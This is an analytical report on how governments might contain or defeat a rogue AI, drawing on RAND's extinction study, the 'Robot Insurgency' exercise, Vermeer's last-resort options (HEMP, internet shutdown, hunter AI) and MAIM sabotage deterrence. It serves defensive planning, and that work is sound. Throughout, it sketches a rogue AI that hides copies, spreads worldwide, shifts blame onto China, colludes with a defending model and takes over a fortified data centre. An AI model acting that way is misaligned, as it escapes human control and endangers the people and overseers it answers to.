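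Some cyberattacks force the victim to replace equipment. The satellite company Viasat shipped nearly 30,000 replacement modems after an attack in February 2022 made many of its customers' modems unusable. But those modems were cheap, and manufacturers could supply more. Disabling AI chips in the same way would be far more damaging to a machine civilisation that couldn't make new ones, though there is no record of anyone doing this on a large scale.

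Finding every copy of an AI would be very difficult. If there were 1,000 copies and searchers had an independent 99 percent chance of finding each one, the chance of finding them all would be 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000. The real odds might be better, because the AI would probably hide many copies in similar ways, and finding one would help searchers find the others.

The worm Conficker shows how persistent software can be. It infected millions of computers from late 2008, and although security companies soon cut it off from the people who controlled it, it was still on hundreds of thousands of machines a decade later. However, Conficker could run on almost any Windows computer of its time, while a powerful AI needs expensive hardware that is easier to locate. Running 10,000 H100-equivalents takes about 12 megawatts, and a power company would normally know which customer was using that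 much.

To weaken an AI, people would therefore have to keep it away from large groups of chips, which they could do without hacking wherever they controlled the buildings. They wouldn't have to delete every copy. More drastic plans are to shut down the global internet or release specialised "tool AI" to hunt the rogue AI.

A machine civilisation would be harder to attack, because it could keep its control systems apart from human networks and allow no outsiders near them. Stuxnet showed that isolation isn't perfect protection, but its developers spent years on the attack and knew what equipment they would find, whereas a machine civilisation might build equipment that no human had seen.

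The AI's greatest weakness could be uniform software. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and staff had to repair many of them in person. If all the robots in a machine civilisation ran the same software, one fault could stop both the factories and the robots meant to repair them. The AI could reduce this risk by running several kinds of software, but it would then have more programs to maintain and protect.

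### Whether defenders gain as much as attackers

Defenders can use AI to find flaws before attackers do. In one project, a model found a way for an ordinary user of a computer system to reach other users' work and data. The attack required five separate steps, and AISI thinks a routine review would probably have missed it. Finding it cost less than £150. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* describes joint work with the NCSC on using AI to strengthen systems, detect intruders and respond automatically. They think organisations that prepare now can keep a defender's advantage.

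Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe provide a theoretical reason for optimism in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019). They argue that as both sides invest more in searching for software flaws, attackers benefit at first but defenders benefit eventually. A simplified version shows why. Suppose a system has 100 flaws. Attackers and defenders each find a share *p* of them independently, and defenders repair a share *r* of those they find before anyone can use them. The expected number left for the attackers is

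100 × *p* × (1 − *rp*).

| Share of flaws each side finds | Left for attackers if defenders repair all they find | If they repair half |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 9 | 9.5 |
| 50 percent | 25 | 37.5 |
| 90 percent | 9 | 49.5 |
| 99 percent | 1 | 50 |

If defenders repair every flaw they find, better AI is dangerous for a while and then makes the system safer. If they repair only half, better AI keeps helping the attackers. The example favors attackers in one way, because two sides using the same AI would tend to find the same flaws, and defenders who searched first could repair them. It also favors defenders, since a single remaining flaw may be enough to get in.

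The pessimistic view is that many organisations can't fix flaws fast enough. The NCSC expects some systems to keep pace with AI-enabled threats while a large number become more vulnerable. It now advises organisations to deal with flaws within hours instead of days, and to disconnect old systems that they can't update. Power and water companies often keep equipment for decades and can't easily turn it off for an update. An incomplete repair may also help little. RAND saw an AI model save time and money by using progress another model had already made in the same system.

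Capable attack tools will probably become widely available too. The NCSC says open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, lag four to six months behind the leading ones. It expects them to match Astra's cyber abilities during 2027, according to Help Net Security. Defenders could download the same models, but they would still have to make the repairs.

A commentary published by RUSI argues that if both sides have comparable AI tools, the advantage will shift to what people still add, such as insiders, rare skills and operations that combine hacking with physical action. In a conflict with an AI that still depended on infrastructure run by people, this would mostly favour people, because they could enter the buildings and unplug the computers. Once robots ran those buildings, the AI would have this advantage. It could also repair its own systems without waiting for thousands of separate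 companies to act.

People would need AI to defend their networks at the speed of an AI attack, and would have to give it wide access to them. If the defending AI was a copy of the attacker, or secretly shared its aims, that access would let the attacker in. People could use older models or models from different companies, and have them check each other's work, but a weaker model might miss the flaws the attacker had found.

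## Scenario studies and exercises on stopping a rogue AI

No government has had to fight a rogue AI, so researchers at the RAND Corporation have worked through hypothetical conflicts and asked officials to do the same. Other writers have considered whether states could prevent such a conflict by threatening to disable each other's AI projects.

### RAND's extinction study

In May 2025, Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the RAND study behind Vermeer's Scientific American article. They tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They took three familiar dangers (nuclear war, engineered diseases and changes to the climate) and asked whether an AI could use any of them to kill everyone. The team worked by analysis, without players, although The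 Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) calls this wargaming.

They found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if it launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, the fires would produce less ash than the asteroid impact that killed off the dinosaurs, and the fallout could not cover all the usable farmland. Civilisation might collapse, but some people would survive.

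The team could not rule out extinction by disease. An engineered pandemic might kill nearly everyone it reached, but some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to find them. By then, according to a passage quoted in The Sociable, the infrastructure that AI depends on today "would almost certainly shut down". This is Heninger's argument applied to a pandemic.

The climate scenario came closest to refuting the hypothesis. Ordinary global warming would leave people somewhere to live, but some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide. A few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the world's yearly output of plastic, could make the planet uninhabitable. The team accepted this as a true extinction threat but found it unclear what an AI would contribute. The AI would have to run a very large chemical industry and hide its purpose from international monitors.

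The team thinks an AI would need four capabilities to cause extinction. One of them, operating without human maintainers, is close to Cotra's idea of self-sufficiency. The team also warns that the three dangers could work together, because the survivors of one catastrophe would be more vulnerable to the next. So even if no single danger could cause extinction, a combination might.

One convincing scenario would refute the team's hypothesis, but failing to find one can't confirm it. *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* objects that the study gives no reason why an advanced AI should limit itself to three methods that people have already thought of. This criticism is fair, although a reader pointed out in a comment under the post that the critics offer no concrete fourth method. None of the three scenarios involves a robot army or a growing machine industry, so the study helps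 little in predicting who would win a long war.

### The robot insurgency exercise

RAND has also tested how officials might react during a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs, starting in spring 2025, of a two-hour exercise called "Robot Insurgency". Participants played senior members of the US National Security Council and had to agree on advice for the president.

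According to the published counts, the four groups had 50 members, of whom 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The officials included former deputy secretaries, civil servants and military officers. One group had a single official among its 12 members, while another consisted entirely of officials.

In the first half, the players learned that a huge cyberattack had hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and the control systems of water and power companies. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries reported similar attacks. Nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that AI agents had carried out the attack on their own, spread through computer systems worldwide, and begun to take over factories. The agents did not communicate, and their motives were unknown.

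The question of who was responsible dominated the first half, because the players wanted to respond very differently to each suspect:

- If China had done it, they considered the attack an act of war. They wanted to mobilise quickly to prevent a Chinese move elsewhere, for instance against Taiwan.
- If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably with China in it.
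- If a rogue AI had done it, they wanted China's help within days to lock down networks and stop the agents from spreading.

The United States could hardly prepare to fight China and ask for its close cooperation at the same time. A rogue AI that shifted the blame to China could set its two strongest opponents against each other. The players did find some measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of essential networks, isolating data centres that the attackers might have entered, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

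In all four runs the players wanted to shut down the machines the attack had compromised, but doubted that the government could do it. They didn't know which systems were most at risk or how to switch off only those. The companies that make and operate the machines would have to help, and many of these companies are foreign. The players also wanted people who could analyse an unfamiliar AI quickly, but most such experts work for AI companies. One group realised it might not be able to trust its own telephones and email.

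Once the players knew they were facing a rogue AI, they wanted to attack it but weren't sure how. Their suggestions ranged from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. They asked for backup systems for finance, food and health care, and for a private channel to the Chinese government that the two countries would set up in advance. Two groups discussed what to tell the public and could not agree on whether civilians should destroy suspicious machines. Some players thought this would help, while others feared people would smash equipment the country needed.

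Many players thought that an AI that had already spread so far might be nearly impossible to stop. This shouldn't count as evidence that it would win, because the organisers had written the spread into the script. Nobody played the AI, so it never ran short of electricity or spare parts or made a mistake. The result also depends on what the players knew about computers and power grids. Repeating the exercise, however often, would not produce an estimate of how likely such a crisis is or how it would end.

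The exercise is much better evidence about planning. Different groups, some including people who had held the jobs they were playing, kept asking for plans and equipment that they believed did not exist. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* reports that governments and companies also lack a common framework for analysing such incidents and don't agree on the best warning signs.

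### High-altitude electromagnetic pulse

A month after publishing the exercise, RAND published a closer study of some of the measures the players had turned to. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers three last resorts: HEMP, a global internet shutdown, and AI tools that would fight the rogue AI. Vermeer told Vox that people put forward such "wild options" as viable ways to respond.

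He deliberately assumes a very bad situation in which the AI has spread around the world or soon will, threatens human survival or the US government, and can function without human maintainers. He considers only measures that the United States could take quickly, alone, and with worldwide effect.

A HEMP attack would use nuclear explosions above the atmosphere to damage electronics and power grids on the ground. Vermeer thinks four assumptions would have to hold:

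1. The pulses would do enough damage to the equipment the AI relies on.
2. The United States would have enough suitable weapons and could deliver them.
3. The attack would hurt the AI more than it hurt humanity's efforts to survive.
4. Other nuclear powers would not respond with their own weapons.

The effect of an electromagnetic pulse is very uncertain. A building with metal walls and no windows cuts the strength of the pulse inside it to about a tenth, and large data centres may be fairly well shielded simply because of how they are built. Vermeer doubts anyone could know the real effect without setting off a pulse. Power lines are more vulnerable than computers, so the attack might work mainly by cutting off the electricity.

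The required number of weapons is large because the pulse is strong over only a small part of the area it reaches. Vermeer estimates that one explosion would strongly affect about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the size of Iceland. Covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 explosions. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take

15 million km² ÷ 100,000 km² = 150 explosions.

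They could not all happen at once, because the atmosphere needs an unknown amount of time to recover after each one. An AI that survived the first few would have some warning of the rest.

Other countries would have even less reason to wait, because the attack would look to them exactly like the start of a nuclear war and would wreck their power grids whatever the Americans intended. Vermeer concludes that a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP) may not be a viable option. He thinks cutting power to the data centres the AI is using would probably be better, if people know which ones they are.

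### Whether a measure hurts the AI more than people

Vermeer's third assumption is the most useful part of the paper because it applies to any drastic measure. A measure that destroys most of an AI's equipment can still be a mistake if it destroys even more of what people need to keep fighting.

Suppose the two sides are equally strong, and a pulse leaves humans with 40 percent of their strength. The result depends on how much the AI keeps:

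| The AI's situation | Strength it keeps | Balance afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Relies on the public grid | 10 percent | Humans are four times as strong |
| Has some power plants of its own | 40 percent | Still equal |
| Has shielded factories and power plants | 80 percent | The AI is twice as strong |

The percentages are invented, but the pattern they show is probably real. HEMP would be most useful against an AI that needs the public grid, but people can often switch off such an AI without nuclear weapons. Against a machine civilisation with protected equipment, it would mostly disarm the humans. It might be worth considering if an AI relied on the grid but had taken control of it and kept people out, though people would then have to survive a very long blackout.

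The outcome also depends on how quickly each side recovers. If both sides fell to 40 percent, but robots repaired the AI's equipment in six months while people needed two years to recover, the apparent draw would become a serious defeat for people.

### Shutting down the internet

A global internet shutdown would aim to stop a rogue AI from copying itself and coordinating its copies. Vermeer considers stopping the systems that route traffic, disabling the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses, and physically disconnecting the network.

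To stop the routing, the US government would quickly have to take control of nearly all the largest network companies at the same time, though most of them are probably based abroad. Even then, it would work only if the AI could not find other routes. The directory would be easier to shut down because American organisations run most of it. But it exists mainly because people remember names better than numbers, and an AI could store the addresses it needed.

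Physically disconnecting the internet would be harder to get around, but it would be an enormous job. The internet has more than 1,000 places where networks exchange traffic, and more than 600 undersea cables in service or planned. Vermeer expects that thousands of people would have to disconnect equipment at hundreds of sites, and that nearly every country would have to agree to it. Satellites and private cables would still carry some traffic. He thinks the internet would slow down rather than stop working.

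Shutting down the internet would harm people immediately, because banks, emergency services, traffic control, armed forces and the control systems of factories and utilities all use it. The shutdown would at best contain the AI. People would still have to find and remove it, and organise the search without the internet.

Whether an internet shutdown was worthwhile would depend largely on timing. An AI's files can reach another data centre in minutes, so a shutdown that took days to arrange would probably come after the AI had spread. Copies with the same aims could then keep working separately. A shutdown would barely affect a machine civilisation with its own cables and radio links, but an AI that earned money online and hired people to do its physical work would lose its income and most of its contact with those people.

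### Sending AI against AI

The third last resort is to release AI tools built to stop the rogue AI. They would be narrower than the rogue AI and have little or no freedom to choose their own goals. Vermeer describes two kinds. "Digital vermin", an idea from his RAND colleague Edward Geist, would copy themselves onto as many computers as possible and use up processing power that the rogue AI could otherwise use. "Hunter/killer AI" would look for the rogue AI and delete it.

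Both would have to be good at breaking into computers. Vermeer thinks developers could manage this, because if a rogue AI had such skills, other systems could presumably have them too. The vermin would also have to adapt faster than the rogue AI could remove them. Ideally they would have an off switch, but the rogue AI might find and use it.

The hunters would have to be strong enough to win and still obey people, and these requirements may conflict. Having to ask permission could make them too slow against an opponent that doesn't, but without that requirement a hunter could become a second rogue AI. Vermeer sees an important advantage for the hunters in being able to use whole data centres openly while the rogue AI had to scrounge for computing power. If people still held 99 percent of the world's AI chips, they could run 99 hunters for every copy of a rogue AI of the same size. That advantage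 would shrink as the rogue AI gained data centres of its own.

Of the three options, tool AI would harm people least if the tools stayed under control, though digital vermin would also slow down computers that hospitals and companies use. Vermeer considers tool AI more likely to work than the other two, but highly speculative.

He suggests using the three options in layers, with tool AI first, an internet shutdown next and HEMP only if everything else failed. The order matters because each step would weaken the one before it. Hunters need a network to reach the rogue AI, so people could no longer easily send them anywhere new after shutting down the internet. Hunters also need working computers as much as the rogue AI does.

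### The local measures left out

Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to stop a rogue AI that has already spread worldwide, but he does not assess every possible response. He leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to data centres or separating parts of a network, though he says they are probably essential to any overall strategy. He also leaves out attempts to deter or persuade the AI, and ordinary military strikes on power plants and computers, which he thinks would be difficult to carry out on a global scale.

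Many local measures together could have a global effect. A powerful AI needs large groups of chips, and five companies own most of them. If those companies and the governments that host their data centres all cut the power, they would remove most of the hardware such an AI could run on without causing a nuclear explosion.

The difficulty would be getting everyone to act. Suppose that 30 countries have data centres large enough to matter, and that each has an independent 95 percent chance of shutting them down in time. The chance that all of them succeed is

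0.95³⁰ ≈ 21 percent.

Prior agreements could make this much more likely, and Vermeer recommends planning with other countries before a crisis. A few failures might also be tolerable, since an AI confined to two or three countries would have less computing power and people would know roughly where it was.

### Deterrence by sabotage

States might also try to prevent a rogue AI by interfering with each other's projects earlier. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that no great power would tolerate a rival building an AI far more capable than people. The rival might dominate everyone else if it kept control of the AI, and everyone would be in danger if it lost control. Other states would therefore sabotage the project, and the expectation of sabotage would deter every government from trying. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction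 (MAIM).

The name MAIM (mutual assured AI malfunction) echoes mutual assured destruction, the idea that the United States and the Soviet Union avoided nuclear war because each could destroy the other in return. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* points out that MAIM relies mainly on stopping a rival's AI project before it succeeds, rather than on retaliation. A country that has suffered a nuclear attack knows it and can still retaliate, but one that notices a rival's AI project too late may have nothing left to threaten.

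*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) treats a regime of mutual sabotage as a possible default and describes how it could escalate from cyberattacks to the destruction of data centres or chip factories. It concludes that the regime would be stable only if each side could see what the other was doing and sabotage it, but critics doubt that either condition would be met.

Dangerous AI projects are hard to detect because the same data centre can be used to train a dangerous new model or to answer customers' questions. Satellites can find a large data centre but can't detect an improvement in software. Suppose analysts watch 20 large AI projects, only one of which is dangerous, and judge each correctly 90 percent of the time. On average they will raise 0.9 correct alarms and 1.9 false ones. About two-thirds of their alarms will be false, so a government that attacked after every alarm would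 start mostly unnecessary conflicts.

*Superintelligence Strategy* relies partly on spies to fill this gap. It also proposes that AI systems could inspect a project and confirm what it was doing without revealing its secrets. These inspections could reduce false alarms considerably, but both sides would have to trust the inspecting systems, and the paper presents the idea as speculative.

### Escalation and protected data centres

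Sabotage could also start the war that deterrence is meant to prevent. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) argues that foreign governments might fear for their countries' survival if the United States alone had powerful AI, and might accept a risk of nuclear war to stop it. That willingness makes their threats more believable, but it also makes mistakes more dangerous. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, is sceptical of deterrence by sabotage. One reason for doubt is that nobody can predict how long sabotage would delay a project, whereas the effect of a nuclear strike on a city is clear.

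*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, argues that states would probably threaten sabotage whether or not anybody gave the practice a name, and that stabilising measures could make such threats more predictable. The original paper suggests explaining in advance which projects are unacceptable and how a government would respond, and building data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. These measures would help if governments took them before a crisis, but a frightened government could still misjudge its rival.

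*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, and the situation would be dangerously unstable. A state could also bury its data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reply that this would be slow and expensive, and that rivals could interfere during construction. Their reply is strongest if dangerous AI arrives soon, because a state with ten years would have time to build underground.

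When an AI project is spread over many sites, sabotage is much better suited to delaying the next AI than to getting rid of one that already exists. Suppose a project has ten sites and attackers have an independent 80 percent chance of disabling each one. If training a new model takes seven sites working together, the attackers need to disable only four, and they will almost certainly succeed. If one site is enough to keep an existing AI running, they have to disable all ten, and their chance of doing so is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent.

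Governments also want to prevent attacks on their own projects. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends that the United States commit to specific responses, such as economic sanctions, if another state steals its AI models or attacks its AI infrastructure. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want to make the country's AI industry more resilient and to prepare for rivals' AI-enabled weapons, however the technology develops. Both are sensible ways to reduce the harm from theft or war. But if they succeed, rivals lose the ability to sabotage American projects, and MAIM depends on that ability.

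Defences that protect a data centre from rivals can also protect a rogue AI from the data centre's owner. An underground data centre with guards, spare parts and its own power plant would be hard for a foreign government to disable. If the AI inside turned against its owner and controlled the doors and the power, it would already have the secure base that Karnofsky describes.

### Why timing matters

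Deterrence of this kind works on governments, which can cancel a project if they think the risk is too high. Once an AI has escaped a government's control, threatening that government achieves little, and the outsiders would have to carry out the attack. The attack's effect would depend on how much industry the AI already had.

Suppose attackers can find and destroy 500 sites in a single campaign, and that the AI's industry doubles its number of sites every year. If the AI starts with exactly 500, each year of delay changes the result:

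| When the attack comes | Sites before the attack | Share destroyed | Time to regain the losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 500 | All | The AI can't rebuild |
| After one year | 1,000 | Half | One year |
| After two years | 2,000 | A quarter | Five months |
| After three years | 4,000 | An eighth | Ten weeks |

Real attackers could strike more than once and build more weapons between strikes. They might also find a few sites that all the others depend on, such as chip plants. The threat of sabotage is strongest while an AI still buys its chips and spare parts from human companies. It can't rebuild without their help, so even a modest attack could set it back for years.

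Governments would also find it hardest to justify an attack then. The AI might have done nothing wrong, and companies and customers would be relying on it. An attack would be expensive and might kill people, all to prevent a danger that many experts still doubted. By the time robot factories had made the danger obvious, the same attack would be much less effective. The players in RAND's exercise had an easier decision because their scenario began with 26 people already dead, but they still spent much of the first half trying to work out who was responsible.
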